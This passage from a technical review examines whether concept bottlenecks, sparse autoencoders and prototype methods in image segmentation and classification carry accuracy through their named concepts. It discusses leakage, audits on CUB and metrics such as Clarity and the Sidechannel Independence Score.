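Another complication is that the entropy rewards positive peaks, but PiPS selects patches by absolute activation. It can therefore present a patch where the channel is strongly negative as evidence that a feature is present, even though the negative value may indicate that something suppresses the channel.

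Adamczyk and colleagues asked 26 people without special training to rate the explanations from 1 to 5:

| Question | Mean rating | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Does the prototype resemble elements of the image? | 3.15 | 3 |
| Do the prototypes in a row share a visual theme? | 3.56 | 4 |
| Is the prototype's feature visible in the image? | 3.60 | 4 |

All three means were significantly above the midpoint of 3, though only barely for resemblance (p = 0.043). The test statistics are far too large for 26 independent answers, so the tests evidently treated every rating as independent, although several came from the same person. This makes the p-values too small, and the result for resemblance may no longer be significant after a correction.

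The ratings for a shared theme are the most relevant to concepts, and they are only moderately favourable. Participants rated only the explanations from PiPS, so the study cannot show that these are better than explanations from ScaleProtoSeg or the unrotated channels. Adamczyk and colleagues show examples in which the patches look random before optimisation and coherent afterwards. Blind ratings of patches from before and after optimisation would have tested this improvement directly. Participants also had to choose between the segmentations of PiPS and ScaleProtoSeg, but the paper does not report the result, which would mostly have reflected the difference between DeepLabV3 and DeepLabV2.

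Even perfectly named channels in the last layer would explain only the final step, a weighted sum. If the network labels a pedestrian as part of a building, the rotated channels may show that building features were active there, but not how the earlier layers produced them. PiPS also uses activation strength without multiplying it by the classifier's weight, so it can favor a channel that contributes less to the class score. For example, a channel with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.01 adds 0.05 to the score, while one with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.8 adds 0.8.

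The method requires a linear classifier at the end of the network. Adamczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to adapt to non-linear decoders and to decoders that predict masks from learned queries.

### Replacing features with sparse reconstructions

The closest equivalent to a semantic bottleneck for a sparse autoencoder would be to pass only its approximate reconstruction $\hat{x}$ to the rest of a segmentation network and measure the mIoU. Published experiments with vision transformers are close to this test but not the same.

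Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, edit latents in vision transformers and observe the change in segmentation. They first compute the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$. After changing one or more latents, they decode them into $\hat{x}'$ and pass

$$x' = e + \hat{x}'$$

to the segmentation layer. If they change nothing, $x'$ equals $x$, so the segmentation is identical however bad the autoencoder is. This is sensible for testing individual latents, because any change in the output must come from the edit. It also means that the network keeps all the information that the latents fail to capture.

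Unlike overlap scores, the edits provide evidence that a latent affects the concept it is named after. Stevens and colleagues removed sand or grass from a segmentation by suppressing the latents for that class, and the rest of the scene stayed intact. These are individual examples, so they do not show how many latents can be edited this cleanly. Some apparent matches were misleading. One DINOv2 latent was active on pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps.

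In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on ImageNet activations from the last layer of DINOv3. They measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations and how well the latents matched the classes of ADE20K. In the table, a class has a match if one latent detects it with an average precision of at least 0.3. The error is the share of the variation between patches that the reconstruction misses.

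| Method | Active features per patch | Reconstruction error on ADE20K | Classes with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clusters | 1 | 62 per cent | 3 per cent |
| PCA | 256 | 35 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 379 | 21 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 6.5 | 70 per cent | 41 per cent |

The Matryoshka autoencoder matches the most classes but loses 70 per cent of the variation. A segmentation network that had to work from its reconstructions might well be less accurate, but the reconstruction error doesn't show by how much. The mIoU would hardly fall if the missing variation concerned lighting or texture that no class depends on, but it could fall further if the outlines of thin objects were lost. Even with the best of these dictionaries, most classes lack a latent that meets this modest standard.

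Evidence from DINOv2 also suggests that clear matches are rare. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) finds that 479 of 491,520 latents, about one in a thousand, track broad categories almost perfectly, and that none of the 61,440 original features do.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) replaced the original features of medical images with sparse ones. Ten sparse features recovered at best 87.8 per cent of the original performance on downstream tasks. This result does not carry over directly to segmentation, which needs information from the features at every location in the image.

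### SegCompass: sparse features beside dense ones

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SegCompass*, built an autoencoder into a complete segmentation system. The task is reasoning segmentation, where the system has to find an object from an instruction such as a request for the mug that matches a plate. It works as follows:

1. A language model that also processes images writes out its reasoning and produces several special tokens for the objects to be found.
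2. A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents encodes the hidden states of one of the language model's middle layers.
3. Further layers combine the active latents into a few concept vectors and join each one to the hidden state of a special token.
4. The joined vectors search the image features of SAM, a large segmentation model, and produce up to six heatmaps.
5. A decoder turns the heatmaps and SAM's image features into masks.

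The latents are not a bottleneck, because the hidden states of the special tokens bypass the autoencoder in step 3 and SAM's dense features go straight to the decoder in step 5. A person can see which latents were active, but the mask may depend mostly on information that never passed through them.

On a test set of gRefCOCO, whose instructions can refer to several objects, the version of SegCompass based on the language model LLaVA-1.5-13B has a cumulative IoU (the total overlap in all images divided by the total union) of 77.3. RAS, which uses the same language model but no autoencoder, scores 77.0. On another test set, SegCompass scores 72.4 and RAS scores 67.9. The systems also differ in their training and other components, so these results show that sparse features are compatible with high accuracy, but not that they improve it.

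Lu and colleagues varied the training method, the reward and the size of SAM's image encoder, but they did not report results without the autoencoder. Replacing the smallest image encoder with the largest raised the cumulative IoU on the ReasonSeg benchmark from 58.8 to 66.5, so accuracy depends considerably on the dense image features.

The evidence about what the latents mean is indirect. More latents were active on the target objects than on the background, and the most active image tokens covered these objects better than randomly chosen tokens. Neither result shows that a particular latent represents a particular concept. Batches with lower reconstruction error also had better masks, which Lu and colleagues interpret as support for their sparse pathway. But simple images may be easier both to reconstruct and to segment, which would produce the same correlation.

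### Concept bottlenecks on transformers and medical images

Recent concept bottlenecks use transformers, mainly for classification. Many use CLIP to score how well an image matches each concept word, which removes the need for concept labels. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether these scores depend on the concept being visible. They compared images of the same class with and without a given part. For birds, the average score was 15.58 with the part and 15.61 without it. Images without the part scored higher in 50 per cent of comparisons for birds and 40 per cent for monuments and ImageNet objects.

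A concept channel with this problem would be of little use in segmentation, because it mostly reflects which class the image belongs to. Kazmierczak and colleagues address this by writing the CLIP score as a sum of contributions from individual patches, attention heads and layers, and separating the contributions linked to the object from those linked to its context. The object contributions give a map of where the concept is, which they test using segmentation. The bottleneck still classifies whole images, so its accuracy does not measure how much accuracy a segmentation transformer would lose by working through such concepts.

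*TRACE* (2026) places a concept bottleneck after segmentation. It predicts concepts from brain scans and tumour masks, then uses them to classify how a glioblastoma has responded to treatment. A doctor can correct a concept and see the classification change, but the concepts do not explain how the masks were produced.

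## Whether the named concepts carry the accuracy

A network with a semantic bottleneck may stay accurate because its later layers recognise a car from evidence of wheels, windows and metal, or because they infer the vehicle type from details of the channel values that are unrelated to the channels' names. The second case is an example of leakage, in which information passes through a concept channel without being part of the concept. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019) argued that a semantic bottleneck shows the engineer what a prediction is based on, but this holds only if little information leaks.

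### A wheel score that reveals the vehicle

Suppose a bottleneck has a single channel, "wheel", and the later layers must label these four kinds of location:

| Location | Channel value | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|
| Car wheel | 0.9 | 1 |
| Bus wheel | 0.8 | 1 |
| Truck wheel | 0.7 | 1 |
| Road | 0.1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the channel detects wheels perfectly and contributes 1 to AUiC. Its stability would also be high, at about 0.87 if wheels cover 1 per cent of the pixels and the three vehicles are equally common. Yet the later layers can label every location correctly by treating values above 0.85 as cars and values between 0.75 and 0.85 as buses. The concept "wheel" does not distinguish between the vehicles, so if the later layers received only the rounded values, they would have to guess the vehicle and would be right for one wheel in three.

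Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If the channel misses a bus wheel, a person might raise its value from 0.1 to 0.9 to record that a wheel is there. The later layers would then label the location "car".

Retained accuracy is weak evidence that a network relies on its concepts, because it could mean either that the concepts are sufficient for the task or that their scores leak information beyond the concepts. If the concept list is insufficient for the task, full accuracy is evidence of leakage.

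### Irrelevant concepts in a segmentation network

One way to test for leakage is to give the bottleneck irrelevant concepts. Losch and colleagues did this with supervised bottlenecks (SSBs) placed after PSPNet's pyramid module. They used between 6 and 86 concepts. They chose these either by hand from a list relevant to street scenes or at random from the remaining parts and materials in Broden+. The relevant concepts gave higher pixel accuracy, but mainly when there were few of them.

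If segmentation depended on what the channels are named after, 86 irrelevant concepts should still have lowered accuracy. They probably didn't because each channel is a weighted sum of the 4,096 channels before it, and this sum varies across a street scene whatever the channel is called. A channel trained on chair legs might respond to poles, for example. With enough such sums, the later layers can recover most of the information needed for segmentation, much as they could from random combinations.

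This would be leakage in the sense that the names no longer describe the information the network uses. But some of the "irrelevant" channels may detect visual properties that furniture and streets share, which is closer to a naming problem. Losch and colleagues measured only pixel accuracy, so overall scores could be similar despite large differences on small classes such as poles or bicycles. A bottleneck with random, untrained weights would be another useful control, since it would show how much accuracy the later layers can recover without concept training.

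### What the softmax removes

Losch and colleagues also trained the 70-concept bottleneck, placed after the pyramid module, with and without a softmax on its concept scores. The network reached an mIoU of 74.7 without the softmax and 43.0 with it.

The softmax makes differences among the weaker scores very small. Raw scores of (5, 1, −1) and (5, −1, 1) have the same highest-scoring channel and differ by 2 in each of the other channels. After the softmax, they differ by less than 0.02 in each of those channels. The sharp fall in accuracy is what we would expect if the later layers had been using such differences to separate classes.

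The unsupervised bottlenecks (USBs) somewhat support this reading, because they reach an mIoU above 75 using only one-hot codes after the same module. Normalised outputs therefore don't prevent good segmentation when the channels can adapt to the task. The SSB's channels are frozen, so any other information needed for segmentation has to come from the exact values of the scores.

However, the softmax also removes legitimate evidence. The scores (4, 3, 2) and (−4, −5, −6) both become (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), although the first set suggests that a part is present and the second suggests that none is. On plain road, where most of the 59 parts are absent, the part channels must still add up to 1. Losing this information would lower accuracy even in a network without leakage.

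Harder optimisation is another possible cause. The small differences remain after the softmax, but the later layers need large weights to use them, and training may not find such weights in 60 epochs. Losch and colleagues report only one result for each version, so their results don't show how much each cause contributes to the 31.7-point drop. A cleaner test would pass each score through its own on-or-off threshold and retrain the later layers, because this would keep the information that no concept is present.

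### Interventions on the concept channels

In his thesis, Losch tested more directly whether classes depend on the right concepts. He grouped the channels by class, lowered every channel in one group to the 5th percentile of its values on the training images, at every position, and measured how much of its IoU each class kept. Only 11 of the 19 classes have related concepts, and some groups are very small. The sky group contains only "cloud", while the person group has 13 body parts plus fabric and skin.

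He used PSPNets trained with smaller batches, which reached an mIoU of 76.2 with the bottleneck after stage 4 and 72.8 with it after the pyramid module. The original network reached 76.2 with the same batch size. These are some of the results, where 1 means no loss:

| Lowered channels | Class | Bottleneck after stage 4 | Bottleneck after the pyramid module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person parts, fabric, skin | Person | 0.00 | 0.00 |
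| Person parts, fabric, skin | Sidewalk | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Car parts | Car | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Car parts | Truck | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Truck wheel and windshield | Truck | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Crosswalk and stone | Road | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Foliage | Vegetation | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Cloud | Vegetation | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Cloud | Sky | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Losch describes the mapping after the pyramid module as nearly one-to-one, except for road and truck. He considers person, car, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle inspectable there. The results for these classes are good evidence that the network uses the channels named after their parts.

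Truck, one of the exceptions, kept 0.76 of its IoU without the truck channels, but only 0.57 without the bus channels, 0.44 without the car channels and 0.31 without the train channels. Anyone who looked only at "truck wheel" and "truck windshield" would therefore miss most of what the network uses to recognise a truck. Some of this may be reasonable, since trucks share parts with other vehicles and the list has only two truck parts.

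After stage 4, a channel's name is a much poorer guide to what lowering it does. Lowering "foliage" had almost no effect on vegetation, while lowering "cloud" removed vegetation, terrain and walls along with the sky. The cloud channel may carry information about all these classes. But the pyramid module comes after this bottleneck and averages over large areas, so changing one channel everywhere also changes the context of every location. The later layers may also fail because they have probably never received a scene with such values.

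This was also the position where PSPNet lost only 0.2 points of mIoU in the main experiments. So the best case of alignment with little loss of accuracy occurred where the concepts were more loosely connected to the classes.

Even a perfect one-to-one result would not rule out leakage. In the wheel example, lowering the channel removes cars, buses and trucks, as expected if the network recognised them by their wheels. This shows that the network needs the channel, but not which part of the channel's information it needs.

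Losch then used the bottleneck after the pyramid module to examine errors. He clustered the 70 concept scores of wrongly labelled pixels and compared each cluster with the nearest cluster of correctly labelled ones. In one cluster of 41 pixels, the network had labelled construction beacons as persons, and the "skin" channel was more than four standard deviations above its average. Losch suspects that the beacons' colour caused this. The concept scores thus provided a plausible clue that was missing from the output alone. Most errors were less systematic, however. The 1,105 error clusters for persons drew on an average of only 1.3 images each.

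### Concept bottleneck models for classification

More evidence on leakage comes from image classification, mainly from concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which predict concepts and then compute the class from them. The concept scores are usually continuous, and a user can correct them to see how the predicted class changes.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, explain that concept bottleneck models (CBMs) should lose accuracy because a practical list of concepts seldom contains everything the task requires. Yet many CBMs match ordinary classifiers, which raises the question of where their accuracy comes from.

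### The audit on CUB birds

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested this on the 11,788 bird photographs of CUB. They first gave classifiers the true concept labels of each image instead of the image. The best classifier chose the correct species out of 200 for 37.5 per cent of the birds. A CBM that started from the images reached 72.6 per cent, and a concept embedding model (CEM), which passes on a vector for each concept as well as a score, reached 76.9 per cent.

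The 37.5 per cent is a reference value, not a ceiling. One crowd worker labelled each image, so the labels contain mistakes, and an image model can use degrees of a concept that a yes-or-no label omits. Saralajew and colleagues make both points. Still, a gap of 35 points or more is too large to credit to the concepts without further evidence.

The usual training labels explain part of it. Most CBMs on CUB learn 112 concepts from labels set by majority vote for each species, so every image of a species has the same labels. These class-level labels match individual images' labels in only about 82 per cent of cases. A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82 per cent on the class-level labels, but the CBM and the CEM score about 95 per cent. They can do this by recognising the species and predicting its typical concepts, including ones that are not visible.

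This also limits what rounding can achieve. Rounding removed the leaked information in the wheel example, but a list of 112 zeros and ones can identify the species by itself. The accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the CBM's scores fell only from 69.0 to 68.5 per cent when the scores were rounded. SSBs learn from labels of individual pixels, which should reduce the problem, although concepts such as "bus wheel" also include the class to be predicted in their names.

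The CEM's predictions partly bypass the scores that a user sees. A linear classifier on those scores reached 69.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.9 for the CEM itself. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the models on the labels of individual images, the gap grew from 7 to 15 points.

They then restricted the image area behind each feature, to see how much species information the concept scores take from outside the relevant part:

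| Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8 per cent | 72.1 per cent |
| 33×33 pixels | 90.4 per cent | 42.8 per cent |
| 17×17 pixels | 84.0 per cent | 32.0 per cent |
| 9×9 pixels | 76.2 per cent | 15.9 per cent |

With patches of 33×33 pixels, species accuracy is close to what the true concept labels support. Removing leakage does not explain the whole fall from 72.1 to 42.8 per cent, because small patches also make real concepts harder to recognise and the networks differ in other ways. Training the 33×33 version on concepts and species together raised species accuracy to 55.0 per cent but made the scores match their intended concepts less closely, lowering concept accuracy to 70.6 per cent.

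### Hiding the evidence for a concept

If a "red wing" score depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower it. Saralajew and colleagues ran this test on the CEM and on the 33×33 model trained only on concepts. The CEM's scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases, so a user would have learned almost nothing from the scores about why the prediction changed.

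The 33×33 model's scores, which range from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437, which was 0.355 more than for a random area. This is a much stronger response, but the model often relied on the wrong part. When it learned from class-level labels, the strongest activation was near the correct part for 80 per cent of head concepts and only 18 per cent of body concepts. It often used the head as evidence for wing, body and tail concepts, because the head identifies the species and class-level labels tie every concept to the species. With labels for individual images, the figures were 59 per cent for head concepts and 46 per cent for body concepts.

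These failures may be rarer in segmentation, where concept training specifies the location of every part. But nobody has applied the occlusion test to an SSB, and its channels also use information from large areas of the image.

Another experiment in the audit gave a result similar to the softmax one. A CBM's score is the product of the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them, so a long feature vector pushes many scores to extremes at once. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 81.6 per cent, while species accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4 per cent. They conclude that the lengths carried information about the species. However, as with the softmax, the change also compresses the scores into a narrow range, which may make the classifier harder to train.

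### Penalising extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. Concept training rewards a score $z_j$ for predicting its concept $c_j$, but nothing stops $z_j$ from encoding more. In an extreme case, it could contain the whole image and still predict the concept perfectly. The extra information is

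$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j),$$

the information that the score provides about the image $X$ once the concept is known. In the wheel example, with equally common vehicles, this is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits at every wheel.

Their remedy is to make the score predictable from the concept alone. Up to a constant factor, the penalty for a yes-or-no concept is

$$\gamma \sum_j \big(f_j(x) - t(c_j)\big)^2, \qquad t(1) = 3, \quad t(0) = -3,$$

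where $f_j(x)$ is the average score for image $x$ and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The penalty pulls the scores for car, bus and truck wheels towards the same value of 3. The model also adds random noise to each score, which blurs the differences that remain.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known properties of the images from the concept list. They then measured what share of the uncertainty about these properties the scores removed, beyond what the listed concepts already explained. The table compares an ordinary CBM with the strongest penalty:

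| Dataset | Leakage: CBM | Leakage: penalty | Accuracy: CBM | Accuracy: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

MPI3D is the clearest case. The listed concepts contain little information about an object's shape, yet the ordinary CBM classified shape almost perfectly. Removing the leakage lowered accuracy by about 75 points, although the model still predicted every concept correctly.

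On photographs, accuracy fell by only two to four points, but the penalty also removed much less leakage. On CIFAR-10, leakage hardly changed, so the loss of 3.3 points is weak evidence of how much accuracy would fall if leakage were removed completely. The result on CUB is also compatible with the much lower reference value of 37.5 per cent. Concept accuracy there was about 96 per cent, which suggests class-level labels. A penalty that ties each score to such a label cannot remove the species information in the labels.

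Almudévar and colleagues think the lost accuracy never came from the concepts, but that doesn't settle whether a user should want to give it up. Saralajew and colleagues cite Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some leakage can be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. They agree that not all leakage is harmful, but want to identify its source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts.

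### Side channels

A model can also carry the missing information openly, in a side channel next to the concepts. Debot and Marra measure how much a model depends on such a channel with the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS):

$$\text{SIS} = P\big(\hat{y}_{\text{with}} = \hat{y}_{\text{without}}\big).$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. To obtain $\hat{y}_{\text{without}}$, they replace the side channel's content with values that do not depend on the image. If 60 of 100 predictions stay the same, the SIS is 0.60.

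Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. The task was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits as concepts. The training objective did not favor the concepts, so the models also used the side channel. A penalty on the difference between the two predictions corrected this for models with a flexible classifier, which became both accurate and independent of the side channel.

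To be accurate on this task, a model with a linear classifier needs the side channel to do part of the calculation, because a weighted sum of yes-or-no concepts cannot express every combination of two digits. Choosing a simple classifier can therefore reduce accuracy even when the list of concepts is complete. Replacing the decoder after a semantic bottleneck with a linear layer would address the complaint that the decoder is too complex, but it could also make the network depend more on leaked information.

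On photographs of celebrities, the loss of accuracy could be very small. The most accurate linear model for the label "young" reached 84.94 per cent without the penalty and 84.75 per cent with it, and the penalty moved much of the weight from the side channel to concepts such as grey hair.

Debot and Marra acknowledge that SIS relies on the concept scores themselves not leaking. An SSB has no side channel, so its SIS would be perfect even if all its accuracy came from leakage.

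### Random words, distillation and concept whitening

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how some recent CBMs can ignore their concepts altogether. These models compute the concept scores as $W_c f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the image's feature vector, and then apply a linear classifier $W_f$. The result is

$$W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x), \qquad W = W_f W_c,$$

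which is an ordinary linear classifier. If $W_c$ has at least as many independent rows as the feature vector has entries, $W_f$ can reproduce any $W$, whatever the concepts are. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, such models exceeded 85 per cent with random strings of letters as concepts, and also with terms from Roman law.

The irrelevant concepts in PSPNet are a milder case of this. Eighty-six sums cannot preserve all the information in 4,096 channels, but they preserve more than six sums do, which is consistent with the shrinking advantage of relevant concepts.

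Tapli and colleagues insert a non-linear step into the concept encoder so that the two matrices no longer merge. This prevents the algebraic shortcut, but a non-linear score can still encode more than its concept. To narrow the remaining accuracy gap, they use distillation, training the concept-based classifier to match both the correct labels and the outputs of a teacher, which is an opaque linear classifier trained directly on $f(x)$.

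Distillation trains only the final layer and adds no side channel, so it cannot put new information into the concept scores. It can still train that layer to use information that has already leaked into the scores. A smaller gap after distillation may therefore mean that the layer makes better use of the concepts or of the leaked information, and accuracy alone is not enough to determine which.

Concept whitening is an earlier method for which its developers claimed little or no loss of accuracy. Losch recommends it for future work on semantic bottlenecks. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace a normalisation layer with the transformation

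$$z = Q^T W (x - \mu).$$

Subtracting the average $\mu$ and multiplying by $W$ makes the channels uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Rotating the axes with $Q$ then makes each chosen channel most active on example images of its assigned concept.

The small loss is plausible because both steps are reversible and the layer keeps all its channels. But it is not evidence that the named concepts are enough for this accuracy, since the network can still use the unnamed channels. Uncorrelated channels can also leak information beyond their named concepts. For example, a whitened wheel channel could still have slightly different values for cars and buses. Concepts such as "wheel" and "car" are also correlated in real scenes, so two uncorrelated channels cannot match both exactly.

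### When concept accuracy misleads

Many papers cite binary accuracy, the share of yes-or-no concept predictions that are correct, as evidence for their concepts, but mistakes about rare concepts barely change it. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) show two bird photographs, one with 28 of CUB's 312 attributes and the other with 30. A model that predicted "absent" for every attribute would be about 90 per cent correct on either photograph.

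They propose the Clarity score, which is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{sparsity}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{precision}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{accuracy}}}.$$

Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive in an image, precision is the share of active concepts that are correct, and accuracy refers to the final class. A harmonic mean stays low if any one of the three is low. Two of their models on CUB illustrate the difference:

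| | Concepts scored by CLIP | Concepts learned from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 83.2 per cent | 77.5 per cent |
| Sparsity | 0.837 | 0.966 |
| Precision | 0.153 | 0.538 |
| Binary concept accuracy | 78.5 per cent | 90.2 per cent |
| Clarity | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The more accurate model activates about 51 concepts per image, of which about 8 are correct. The other activates about 11, of which about 6 are correct. The model with better concepts is 5.7 points less accurate at identifying species, although the two models also differ in how they select concepts. Binary accuracy can be high even when most activated concepts are wrong. A third model had a precision of only 0.175 but a binary accuracy of 88.2 per cent, close to that of the model with the best concepts.

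Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people to judge from the active concepts whether a model had classified an image correctly. Average trust in a model had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone, so precision accounts for most of the agreement between trust and Clarity.

Clarity is based on low precision as a sign of leakage, so it would not detect the leakage in the wheel example, where the concept is always correct. The classifier in these models still receives the continuous scores of the active concepts, so it could use small differences between those scores.

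Pooling all the concepts into one accuracy figure can hide that a model does worse than a constant guess. In work on recognising pain in sheep, pooled concept accuracy was 0.801, but a constant guess would have scored 0.869. Reporting each concept's accuracy next to its own constant guess would show which concepts the model can recognise.
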